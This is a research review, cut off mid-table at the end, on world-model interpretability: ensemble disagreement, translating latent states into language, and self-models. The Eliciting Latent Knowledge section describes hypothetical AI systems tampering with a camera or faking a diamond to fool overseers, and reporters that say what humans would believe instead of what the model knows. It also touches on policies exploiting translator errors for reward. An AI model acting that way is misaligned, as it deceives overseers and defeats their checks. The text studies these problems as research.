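### Why an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction

Suppose $M$ ensemble members predict $\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_M$ for a quantity whose true value is $y$, and their average prediction is $\bar\mu$. Their average squared error splits into two parts:

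$$\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-y)^2=(\bar\mu-y)^2+\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

Disagreement between ensemble members measures the variance of their predictions, but not the squared error of their mean prediction. If five members predict that a cart will be at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, the variance is 0.004. If the cart is actually at 3 metres, the squared error of the mean is 1. Adding more members with the same error would not increase the disagreement.

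In the driving study, the ensemble's five members predicted from the same imagined state. If that state no longer represented the obstacle, none of their predictions could reflect it. When their disagreement was used to tell rollouts with obstacles from those without, the AUC was 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. With 200 independent sequences, an AUC would typically vary by about 0.04 by chance, so neither result is distinguishable from guessing.

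An uncertainty measure is not meant to detect obstacles, and a model might predict scenes with and without obstacles equally well. But a rollout can lose an obstacle only if it had one, so if disagreement measured whether obstacles were lost, it should have been higher in the rollouts with obstacles.

The control-task study adds a different problem, because disagreement is calculated afresh at each imagined state. Suppose a rollout places a walking robot upright when the real robot has fallen. The next step from an upright posture is familiar, so the ensemble members' predictions agree, and the earlier mistake no longer shows up as disagreement. Summing disagreement over the whole rollout would preserve any earlier rise but still miss errors that all the members shared.

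Disagreement does tend to rise with later prediction error in some models. Vakalis tested five predictors that shared a frozen image encoder and measured the rank correlation between the two quantities, where 1 means they put the cases in exactly the same order and 0 means no consistent relationship. The correlation was 0.68 for actions from a task policy but only 0.03 for random actions. In separate tests, it was 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel.

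Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured physical error directly in a model that has a frozen image encoder and predicts how a robot will push a T-shaped block. The rank correlation between this error and disagreement fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 after 15. But average disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, so they did not reproduce the attractor effect seen in RSSMs. Disagreement can therefore become a less useful indicator of error even when it does not fall.

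### What low disagreement can establish

Low disagreement at an imagined state means that networks trained on similar data predict similar next states from it. If low disagreement went with small errors in earlier tests under the same conditions, the next prediction is probably accurate. Low disagreement doesn't prove that the imagined state matches the real one, that it still contains a particular obstacle, or that the environment still works as it did in training.

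Ensemble disagreement clearly failed as a warning of physical error in the block-pushing study. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, physical error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. Changing the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times. Disagreement can therefore rise just because the images look unfamiliar. The ensemble had only three members, each trained far less than the released model, but the released model also made little use of the block's past motion, which would have revealed the slippery floor.

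A DreamerV3 experiment suggests that RSSM rollouts can also miss changes in friction. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) reduced the friction under a simulated walker from 0.5 to 0.1. The walker's real reward fell from about 650 to about 200, but their measure of how much the imagined motion departed from constant velocity stayed flat. They tested one task, and each rollout started from only five observations, which may not have been enough to reveal the change.

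Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, tested uncertainty measures on DreamerV3 by replacing the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. Ensemble disagreement barely changed, staying at 0.91 to 1.04 times its level with the original actions across four tasks. In one of the other world models they tested, ensemble disagreement rose more than fourfold on a walking task.

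Their alternative changes how the prior is trained. Wen and colleagues replace the fixed 1% of a uniform distribution in DreamerV3's predictions with a learned share called doubt. For a variable with $K$ classes, the prior becomes

$$p(z)=(1-u)\,\hat p(z)+\frac{u}{K},\qquad u=\frac{W}{W+S},$$

where $\hat p$ is the network's prediction, $S$ is the total evidence the network outputs for it, and $W$ is a constant. Doubt $u$ also has a lower limit of 1%. An extra loss term lowers $S$ where experience does not support a high value. On DreamerV3, random actions raised doubt to between 1.30 and 2.33 times its usual level. This shows that doubt responds to unfamiliar actions, but not that low doubt guarantees an accurate rollout.

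They also opened a previously sealed room in a maze. Disagreement within an ensemble of DreamerV3 models was usually lower in the new room than in familiar places, giving an AUC of 0.21 for separating the two. One-step prediction error was usually lower there too. The room had familiar walls, so low disagreement about the next image may have been correct even though the room was new.

Comparing predictions with new observations can reveal problems that disagreement misses. On the slippery floor, the gap between the predicted latent and the one encoded from the next image rose to 2.08 times its usual level. But this check requires the robot to act first, so it can't show in advance that a 15-step plan is safe.

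## Translating latent states into natural language

A probe recovers one quantity that a researcher chose in advance, but most people who need to judge an imagined plan before a robot carries it out would rather read a sentence, such as "the robot picks up the cup and puts it in the sink". Some researchers have trained translators that generate such sentences from latent states. A translator is in effect a probe that outputs text, so it needs the same controls as any other probe. Its mistakes can be harder to spot because its sentences are fluent even when the latent state contains none of the information in them.

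### Training Somniloquy

In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) added a translator to DreamerV3 and called the result Somniloquy. A linear layer turns the $h$ and $z$ from each step into a vector of fixed length. A transformer encoder processes the whole sequence of vectors, and a transformer decoder writes a description one word at a time.

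The correct description comes from a narrator, a set of rules that Barker and Leonetti wrote for each environment. The narrator turns the simulator's true state, such as the positions of objects, into a description of what happened. For example, a rule might add "collects wood" whenever the player's wood supply increases. The world model never receives this true state, and the translator needs the narrator only during training.

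If $w_n$ is the narrator's $n$th word, the translation loss for a sequence of $M$ latent states is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}}=-\sum_n\ln p(w_n\mid h_{1:M},z_{1:M},w_{<n}).$$

During training, the decoder receives the narrator's earlier words $w_{<n}$. After training, it continues from its own words, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the description.

The researchers translate a plan by passing the latent states of an imagined rollout to the translator. The translator was trained on posterior states, but the states in an imagined rollout are prior states. The same switch weakened the obstacle probe in the driving study.

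The translation loss can also train the RSSM. By default, Somniloquy adds it to the world model's loss with a weight of 10, which pushes the latent state to encode whatever the narrator describes. In a second version, Barker and Leonetti blocked the translation loss's gradients from reaching the RSSM, so only this version tests what DreamerV3's latent states normally encode. The two versions translated about equally well, which suggests that DreamerV3's usual objective already captures much of what the narrators describe.

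### Comparing translations with what happens

Barker and Leonetti translated 16-step plans, carried them out, and compared each translation with the narrator's description of what happened. They did this in Crafter and in AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D home simulator. In AI2-THOR, the agent earned a reward for picking up each new object in a kitchen. They trained five times with different random seeds.

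They scored the translations with BLEU-4, which measures how many of a translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in the reference description. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences that match, a translation of the same length as the reference scores

$$\text{BLEU-4}=(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Suppose the translation is "the robot walks to the table and picks up the red cup", but the robot actually picks up a red knife. Only the last of the 12 words is wrong, so the BLEU score is $(\tfrac{11}{12}\cdot\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9})^{1/4}\approx0.90$. A high average score can therefore hide mistakes that matter a great deal to the reader.

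Scores were high throughout training in Crafter but lower and more variable in AI2-THOR, where the translation task was harder. Letting the translation loss shape the latent state made no significant difference to the agent's reward in Crafter, but in AI2-THOR the reward appeared higher and more consistent.

A single comparison isn't enough when the environment is random, because a correct plan can turn out differently. Barker and Leonetti therefore built a MiniGrid world (a simple grid of squares) with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. They translated 30 imagined rollouts from each starting state and used the translations to estimate how often each destination came up. They then measured the total variation distance between the estimated probabilities $\hat p$ and the true ones $p$:

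$$\mathrm{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_i|\hat p_i-p_i|.$$

If a teleporter has two equally likely destinations and 18 of 30 translations mention the left one, the distance is 0.1. Even a perfect model and translator would average about 0.07 here, because 30 samples rarely split exactly in half. Barker and Leonetti found that the translations matched the true probabilities "somewhat accurately". They could not tell whether the remaining difference came from the world model or from the translator.

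### Training a policy on translations

A translator can also turn a written goal into a reward. In a small grid world from the BabyAI suite, Barker and Leonetti trained Somniloquy on 50,000 steps of random actions, without rewards. They then froze it and trained four policies, each to go to a particular object such as a red key, entirely in imagined rollouts. Each policy received a reward of 1 at the first imagined state where the translation of the rollout so far contained the goal.

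All four policies succeeded every time in the real environment after 100 updates. Inside the model, they learned about as fast as policies whose reward predictor had been trained on the true reward. Learning was slower when the reward came only at the end of each rollout, because states after the agent had reached the object got the credit.

This is a harder test than comparing sentences, because a policy will exploit a translator's mistakes when they make reward easier to get. If some imagined states had produced "went to the red key" when the agent was elsewhere, the policy could have learned to reach those states and then failed in the real environment. That didn't happen, but the world was small, its layout never changed, and random exploration had probably covered most of it.

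### What a matching translation proves

The narrator determines what the translator can write about. If the narrator's rules don't cover the player's health, no translation will mention it, even if the latent state encodes it accurately. The wording also comes from the narrator, so a translation that begins "I will" is not evidence of self-report.

The translator also learns what usually happens. If a mug is on the counter in 90% of the training episodes, a translator that ignored the latent state could write "the mug is on the counter" every time and be right 90% of the time. This is a particular concern in Crafter, because Barker and Leonetti used the same map throughout each training run, so the translator could have learned facts about the map without getting them from the latent state. One control would be to train another translator on latent states shuffled between episodes and see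 how well it scores.

Comparing a translation with the real outcome involves two possible sources of error, as Barker and Leonetti acknowledge. Suppose the agent does in fact collect wood:

| Imagined plan | Translation | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Collects wood | "Collects wood" | Match |
| Collects nothing | "Collects nothing" | Mismatch caused by the world model |
| Collects wood | "Collects nothing" | Mismatch caused by the translator |
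| Collects nothing | "Collects wood" | Match, although the translation misdescribes the plan |

The last row is the most troubling for interpretation because a translator that describes what usually happens can match reality while misdescribing the model's imagined future. A high score then shows that the system predicts well, but not that its translations reveal the model's plan.

### Translating a frozen Dreamer model

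In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) partly separated the two kinds of error. Their system, FOREWARN, helps a real robot arm choose between several possible plans. They trained DreamerV3 without rewards on recorded attempts at each task, froze it, and connected it to Llama 3.2, a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters. A new linear layer passes 16 predicted latent states, spread over 64 steps, to the language model in place of images. They trained this layer and a small set of added weights on descriptions they wrote by hand.

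They then checked whether each description matched what the robot did, such as whether it held a cup by the handle or the rim. The table compares FOREWARN with systems that received other inputs. The two systems without fine-tuning used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of Llama, so they differ from the others in the model as well as the input.

| Input | Cup | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Latent states from the real future images | 92% | 77% |
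| Predicted latent states (FOREWARN) | 87% | 75% |
| Real future images, no fine-tuning | 61% | 43% |
| Current images and planned actions, fine-tuned | 37% | 36% |
| Predicted images, no fine-tuning | 36% | 33% |

The top row involves no prediction, so its errors come from the encoder or the translator. Using predicted latent states lowers accuracy by only another two to five percentage points. The model fine-tuned on current images and actions had the same training descriptions as FOREWARN, so its low accuracy suggests that the world model's predictions helped FOREWARN a lot. But the model without those predictions received the actions as text, which language models handle badly, and this may account for some of the gap.

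Wu and colleagues attribute most of FOREWARN's remaining failures to the world model, but their own breakdown is less clear. In the cup task, the world model was accurate in 80% of cases and the descriptions in 90%. In the bag task, the world model was accurate in 75% and the descriptions in 70%. Each task had 20 trials, so the gap in the bag task is a single trial.

FOREWARN's training also differs from Somniloquy's because Wu and colleagues paired predicted latent states with descriptions of what the robot actually did. Suppose the world model always predicts that the gripper will be slightly too far left, so it predicts a miss in cases where the real gripper grasps the handle. The translator could learn to write "grasps the handle" for these predicted misses, which would make its descriptions more accurate about the world but less accurate about what the model predicted.

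The researchers also tested automatic scores on 48 descriptions of three outcomes: grasping the handle, grasping the rim and failing to grasp the cup. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share, often gave similar scores to pairs describing the same outcome and pairs describing different ones. GPT-4o separated them much better. Scoring by word overlap is less of a problem for Somniloquy, because its narrator follows fixed rules, but the cup and knife example shows that a small difference in wording can still change the meaning greatly.

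Putting the predictions into words made them more useful. FOREWARN raised the robot's success rate from 30% to 80% with the cup and from 20% to 70% with the bag. A classifier trained to predict success directly from the latent states did equally well under the original instructions, but when the researchers told the system that the cup's handle was covered in oil, the classifier's success rate fell to zero, while FOREWARN's stayed at 80%. The description "grasps the handle" was still correct, and the language model could infer from the new instructions that the robot should no longer grasp the handle.

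### Predicting outcomes from a policy's latent state

*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) presents DILLO, a system that predicts in language what a robot's planned actions will do, without using a world model. From the latent state the robot's policy computes for the current observation and the next planned actions, a language model generates a description of what will happen and a verdict on whether the actions will help with the task. The training descriptions and verdicts come from a vision-language model that receives images of the actual outcome and exact positions from the simulator.

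The larger version's verdicts were correct an average of 91.4% of the time across three MetaWorld tasks and 86.7% across five LIBERO task suites. Ten people with a background in robotics or computer vision rated the descriptions' accuracy at 3.62 out of 5.

In Pappa and colleagues' experiments, a model that received the future observation described movements more accurately than DILLO on all five LIBERO suites, scoring 0.71 to 0.91 compared with 0.59 to 0.71. These results don't establish their conclusion that the policy's latent state and planned actions contain about as much information about the outcome as the full sequence of observations.

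It is also unclear how much the latent state contributes. If the planned actions move the gripper left, a model can write "the gripper moves left" from the actions alone. The models that DILLO beat were given the current observation but not the planned actions, and they were not fine-tuned. Pappa and colleagues tested versions without the descriptions, without some of the training stages and without the language model, but a version without the latent state would be the most useful comparison for interpretation.

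### The reporter problem

A translator could learn to write what a person watching video from a camera would believe, even when the world model represents something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this problem with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

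To predict the video correctly, the model may have to represent the tampering. The researchers therefore want to train a reporter, a network that takes the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply training answers only for situations they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers:

- A direct translator converts the model's internal state into human concepts. If the model represents what is at each location in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and answers from that.
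- A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the model, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers wherever people understand the situation, so they have the same training loss. They disagree when a fake diamond fools the camera. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people answer 10 of 1,000 training questions incorrectly, the human simulator can match all 1,000 answers, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990.

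The systems above differ in how exposed they are to this problem, because their training descriptions come from different sources.

| System | Source of the descriptions | If the camera is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Somniloquy | Rules applied to the simulator's true state | The description can still be correct |
| FOREWARN | People describing recorded robot behaviour | The description is likely to be wrong |
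| DILLO | A vision-language model with images, exact positions and the outcome | The description can be correct if the positions reveal the problem |

An ideal observer with the same observations and actions could infer anything an RSSM's latent state contains about the current episode. The reporter problem arises when the model infers something that the people writing the descriptions would miss. This is unlikely to matter in a small grid world but could matter for a robot whose plans are too complicated for people to follow, especially if its policy learns from translations, as in BabyAI. If the translator is a human simulator, that policy would earn reward for any outcome that looks like success.

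### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to improve the training answers. In one, a person operates the building, tries to fool another person, and then labels what really happened. But a reporter could also fit these labels by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would still miss tricks that depend on something no human understands.

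The Alignment Research Center, which produced the original report, received 197 proposals in a contest in early 2022 and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. It found a counterexample to each of the main approaches.

One approach is to train the reporter in simulations where the correct answers are available, as Somniloquy does. The Alignment Research Center objects that nobody can build simulations realistic and varied enough to cover the real world, and that a reporter may translate directly in simulation but not outside it.

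Another way to test a reporter is to edit the model's internal state until the reporter's answer changes, run the model forward, and check that the reporter's other answers change sensibly. Researchers have used similar interventions on RSSMs. However, a reporter could learn to detect the edit and then answer as a person would if asked to imagine the changed situation. Its answers would be consistent without describing the model's state.

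A prize-winning proposal, *ELK contest submission*, makes the model predict future observations from the reporter's answers. A human simulator would leave out information that the model needs for accurate predictions, so training should favour a direct translator. The objection is that the reporter could encode the missing information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check.

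*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Anthropic, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. One network turns a model's internal activations into text, and a second network tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it needs no example descriptions. When automated agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than the baselines. This is evidence that the text contains useful information. But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each sentence is true, because the two networks could pass information through word choice rather than meaning.

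*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on answers from evaluators of varying quality, tells the model which quality applies, and then asks for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had also considered a version of this idea. It worried that the model would learn how the training labels depend on the stated quality, and then behave unpredictably when asked for a quality that no real evaluator could provide.

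None of these methods guarantees a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues rejected any method that had even one plausible counterexample, because they feared that methods suited to current systems would fail on more capable ones without much warning. A method that fails this standard could still work well on current world models.

Simulators make it possible to test whether a translator leaves out information that the latent state contains. Researchers could train a translator for an RSSM using only scenes where the camera shows what is really happening, then test it on scenes where an object has been swapped behind a screen. A probe trained on the simulator's true object labels would check whether the latent state represents the swap. The translator would fail the test if it still described the original object when the probe detected the swap.

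## Whether latent variables describe the agent itself

A walking robot's world model can encode plenty of information about the robot, such as its knee angle, without containing anything the robot uses as a description of itself.

### Five kinds of information about an agent

Someone who says that a latent state "represents the agent" could mean any of five things, and RSSM training rewards only some of them.

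| What the latent state might provide | Example for a walking robot | Does RSSM training reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the body | The left knee's motor is weak | Yes, if it helps predict observations or rewards |
| Information about past actions | The robot has just pushed off with its left leg | Yes, if it helps predict observations or rewards |
| Information about likely success | The robot is about to fall | Partly, through reward and continuation prediction |
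| A model of its own policy or internal states | The policy usually turns left at a junction | No |
| A report about itself | A message that the left knee is weak | No |

How likely an agent is to succeed depends on both the agent and its surroundings. For example, a low expected reward for a robot at the edge of a cliff reflects the cliff as much as the robot.

An RSSM doesn't learn to predict the agent's own actions, because its objective measures the probability of observations and rewards given those actions. If we leave out rewards, the log-probability of a whole episode splits into two sums:

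$$\ln p(x_{1:T},a_{1:T})=\sum_t\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a_{<t})+\sum_t\ln p(a_t\mid x_{\le t},a_{<t}).$$

RSSM training raises a lower bound on the sum over observations but leaves out the sum over actions, which measures how well a model predicts what the agent will do next. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose agents that learn to predict both their observations and their own actions, which the paper calls self-prediction. If such an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself, it can treat its own choice as evidence about what the copy will do.

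Adding a loss for predicting actions does not necessarily produce a model of the policy. *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (Han and Yilmaz, 2026) adds a network that infers the action behind each change of state, which favours latent states that carry more information about actions. But if a robot arm has just moved left, the command was probably "left" whichever policy chose it, so the network can infer actions accurately without learning anything about how the policy chooses them.

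A probe could easily suggest that an RSSM models its own policy when it doesn't. Dreamer's policy computes its action probabilities from $h_t$ and $z_t$, so a flexible enough probe, such as the policy network itself, can always recover those probabilities from the same variables, even if the policy has random weights.

### Why the posterior is about the causes of observations

The posterior is a state of the agent, but it can carry information about something else, just as the height of the mercury in a thermometer is a state of the thermometer that carries information about the room's temperature.

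The exact posterior that an RSSM's encoder approximates has the form

$$p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\;\propto\;p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)\,p(z_t\mid h_t).$$

A value of $z_t$ gets a high probability if it makes the image likely and was already plausible given the memory. Each value is therefore a candidate explanation of the image. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues, 2023) describes predictive coding, an influential theory of the brain, in similar terms. According to the theory, the brain infers the external causes of its sensations by constantly predicting those sensations.

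The robot's body can be one of those causes, but nothing in the formula marks it as the robot's own. Given the same $h_t$, an identical robot's knee in the same place would produce the same image and the same posterior.

Dreamer's policy does not receive the spread of the posterior, although the spread may seem a better candidate for self-description because it looks like the agent's assessment of its own uncertainty. The policy receives only $h_t$ and a sample $z_t$. If the posterior is (0.9, 0.1) in one case and (0.6, 0.4) in another, and the model draws the more likely value both times, $z_t$ is the same. The policy can then act more cautiously in the uncertain case only if $h_t$ carries information about the uncertainty.

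### Conditions for self-description

Philosophers have long asked what makes an internal state represent something rather than merely correlate with it. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that the state's relation to the thing must help explain how the system succeeds at its tasks. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three tests for whether a component of a neural network represents a property. The component must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the component must be able to misrepresent the property.

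Self-description needs something more, because the system has to use the information as being about itself. Suppose a robot's left motor delivers half its normal power, and a researcher thinks that a latent variable $m$ describes this fault. Four conditions have to hold:

- $m$ tracks the fault, so it takes different values for a weak motor and a healthy one.
- $m$ depends causally on the fault. If motors were weak only on icy floors during training, $m$ might be tracking ice. Weakening the motor on a dry floor should change $m$ as well.
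- $m$ can misrepresent the fault. Thick mud might push $m$ to the value for a weak motor, and the robot would then push too hard when it got back to firm ground.
- The system uses $m$ as information about itself. The robot should push harder with its left leg wherever it walks, but it shouldn't expect another robot's left leg to be weak.

Tracking, causal dependence and the possibility of error matter for any interpretation of a latent variable, including one about a cart's position. For the variable to count as self-description, the system must also use the information as being about itself, which is the hardest condition to test.

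### Introspection in language models

Most recent work on self-description concerns language models, which can at least answer questions about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The state must influence the description internally, so the model can't infer its state from its own earlier outputs. Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, an internal representation of the state as a state of the model. A model that says "love" because someone stimulated its "love" neurons would fail this last criterion.

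The internality requirement suits internal states better than bodies, because a robot can reasonably discover a weak motor by observing its own limp. Lindsey also notes that a system could introspect without putting anything into words, so an RSSM's lack of language does not rule out introspection.

To test whether a model's self-reports depend on its internal states, Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The experiment did not directly demonstrate a metacognitive representation, and Lindsey described the ability to detect injected concepts as highly unreliable.

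Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give a simpler explanation. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is unusually long could detect many injections without monitoring anything as its own state. They tested four open-weight models with prompts that pushed the model towards a concept without directly editing its activations. The models often reported these cases as injections, even when told how to distinguish the prompts from injections. The models may therefore be detecting that something is unusual, whatever the cause.

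*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that one group of internal features responds to injected vectors and suppresses a second group, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". The ability to detect injections came from later training. Before that training, Gemma3-27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Afterward, it gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at one strength. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%.

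Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, asked three models which of ten positions in a text had received an injection. The models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. A small set of attention heads affected whether a model reported an injection, and one or two others affected which position it chose. Performance depended heavily on how the positions were labeled. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

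Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. Singh and colleagues also require the model to have a separate representation of its own states, which a high detection rate alone can't establish.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) looks for representations that a model is ready to put into words. After a model is trained as an assistant, these include signs of self-monitoring. For example, the concept "fictional" becomes active when the model plays a character other than Claude. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call such results preliminary signatures of self-monitoring,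 but urge caution because the model has no body, no lasting memory of events and a different sense of self.

A robot controlled by an RSSM has a body and a recurrent state that persists from step to step, but its training gives it no comparable reason to monitor itself. The closest equivalent of concept injection would be to alter $h_t$ and check whether any part of the agent treats the alteration as a fault rather than as a change in the scene.

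### Predicting that a robot will fail

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) shows that information about likely success can be far from self-description. The paper studies OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), not an RSSM, that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In 500 runs on ten simulated household tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 51.6% of the time.

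At each time step, a logistic regression used the model's activations, averaged over the last 40 steps, to predict whether the run would end in failure. On held-out runs, its AUC was 0.80 overall, 0.68 over the first 80 steps, and 0.75 over steps 240 to 319. Part of the higher overall figure may reflect elapsed time, since successful runs end early and most late frames come from failures.

The activations clearly carry information about the outcome, but that information may describe the task rather than the robot. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of runs at putting a book in a caddy and 12% at putting two moka pots on a stove. On those two tasks alone, a predictor that recognized only the task would have an AUC of about 0.84. Recognizing the task would help less across all ten tasks, because some had success rates near 50%. Rogers and colleagues compare their predictor with one that receives no input,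 which does not rule out this explanation. A better baseline would receive the task's name, the elapsed time and the raw images.

The choice of layer further weakens the case for self-description. The activations came from layer 0, at the start of the network, and were averaged over the parts that represent the image. If someone damaged the later layers so badly that the robot could no longer grasp anything, the layer 0 activations for the same image and instruction would not change. They could reflect the damage only after it had changed what the camera saw.

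The study also gives no evidence that OpenVLA uses the information to forecast its own failure. The researchers trained the regression as a separate model. It would be evidence of self-description if a robot stopped or asked for help when this part of its activations changed, and did so because of its own chance of failing rather than because the scene looked difficult for any robot.

### The case for a generous reading

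There is a serious argument that these conditions are too strict. Taniguchi and colleagues point out that a world model can cover the agent's body, including signals from inside it, as well as its surroundings. They also show that the lower bound used to train such models is the negative of variational free energy, the quantity that brains minimize according to the free-energy principle. If brains learn about their bodies by reducing prediction error, an RSSM could learn about the agent's body in the same way.

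An agent's body is also present in every episode and responds to the agent's commands more directly than anything else does. A model that predicts the effects of actions has to learn which things respond this way, and the policy uses this information to control that same body. On this view, a latent state can be about the agent without an extra label meaning "me". Similarly, a car's speedometer is about that car because of how it is connected and used, even though it has no label identifying the car.

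The deflationary reply builds on Singh and colleagues' point that a state is not about something merely because it varies with it. Defenders of the generous reading can answer that the policy also uses the state. But a thermostat uses its own temperature reading to control its heater, and calling that a self-model would make the term nearly meaningless.

A stronger objection is that an RSSM can learn from recordings of another robot. Training on the same images and actions would produce the same kind of latent state, even though the body in the images would not be the learner's own. The latent state represents whichever body responds to the actions in its input. When that body is the agent's own, the latent state can serve as a basic body model, so it is reasonable to say that it describes the agent's body. This does not give us reason to think that an RSSM models its own policy or uncertainty.

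### Self-models in robots

Researchers have built robots with explicit models of their own bodies. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot, without labels, to find itself in images that also contained a person or an identical robot. The model learned to tell whether the robot's joint readings and an image came from the same moment. The readings should match one of the bodies in the current frame but are unlikely to match any body in a frame from another time. The model chose the correct body more than 99.5% of the time, even next to an identical robot.

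Chen and colleagues then used the chosen outlines to train a second network that predicts, from the joint readings, which points in space the robot's body occupies. The robot used these predictions to reach for a lamp and succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts. When the researchers swapped some of the outlines for those of the other body, the predicted body began to include parts where the other body stood. This system comes close to meeting all four conditions for the body. It tracks the robot's shape but can misrepresent it, and the robot uses it to plan movements. But the researchers built the self-model as a separate component, so its success doesn't show that one would arise in an RSSM.

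*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a legged robot that identifies which of its legs are missing. It was right in 16 of 18 tests and took about nine and a half minutes each time. The method is again a purpose-built search over possible body shapes.

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, looked for a self that emerged through learning without being designed. They trained one policy on a repeating cycle of walking, turning on the spot and bobbing up and down. A large group of neurons stayed much more stable than the rest as the behaviour changed. Freezing this stable group while the robot learned a new behaviour preserved performance better than freezing an equally large group of other neurons, and damaging the stable group did more harm.

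Jhunjhunwala and colleagues define a self as continuity through change and do not claim that the agent has self-reflective awareness. They argue that the stable neurons must encode the agent because it is the only thing common to every task. But the floor, gravity and the format of the observations also stayed the same, so the stable neurons could encode any of these. Changing the robot's body while keeping the floor, and then changing the floor while keeping the body, would help to separate these possibilities.

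### The nearest evidence for RSSMs

No published study seems to have tested directly whether an RSSM has a self-model. The closest experiments vary the strength of a simulated robot's motors. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) trained versions of DreamerV3 on a walker whose motor strength and gravity varied between episodes. They call both quantities "context", a term that covers lasting properties of the environment or the agent. They studied how well the agent performs with new values, not whether it represents weakness as a property of itself or of the world.

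Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, argue that an ordinary recurrent state is slow to pick up such properties because they compete with everything else it stores. They added a separate encoder that infers the context from recent experience. When the walker received numerical observations and faced values outside the training range, their agent scored 0.78 and ordinary DreamerV3 about 0.75. Two versions that received the true values scored 0.70 and 0.75.

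Ordinary DreamerV3 did about as well as the versions that were given the motor strength. Its recurrent state may encode motor strength inferred from experience, or the agent may have learned a way of walking that works across a wide range of strengths. We can't tell which from the scores alone, but probing $h$ for motor strength would help.

In another task, where an agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, Röder and colleagues changed one of the eight numbers their encoder produces. The imagined ball then moved as if gravity were stronger and the string shorter. A single learned variable mixed a property of the world with a property of the agent's equipment, so we can't assume that an RSSM represents the two separately.

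### A test with a hidden fault

A direct test requires a fault that is in the agent rather than its surroundings and that no single image reveals. The test could use two identical carts, one driven by the agent and the other by another program. The two drivers occasionally stop and swap carts, and a light shows which cart the agent is driving.

An agent drives one of two carts, each of which normally accelerates at the rate its driver commands. In some episodes, the agent's transmitter halves every command. In others, a headwind reduces the acceleration of both carts by 1 m/s². If the agent commands 2 m/s², its cart accelerates at 1 m/s² in both cases. If it commands 3 m/s², the cart accelerates at 1.5 m/s² with the faulty transmitter and at 2 m/s² in the wind. A model that stores several commands and their results can therefore distinguish the faulty transmitter from the wind.

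After training an RSSM on many such episodes, the researcher would let the agent drive one cart with a faulty transmitter, then stop both carts and show the model one image in which the light has moved to the other cart. The model would then predict what happens next without further images. The table gives the acceleration it should predict if both drivers command 2.

| What the latent state encodes | Cart the agent now drives | Cart it has left |
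|---|---|---|
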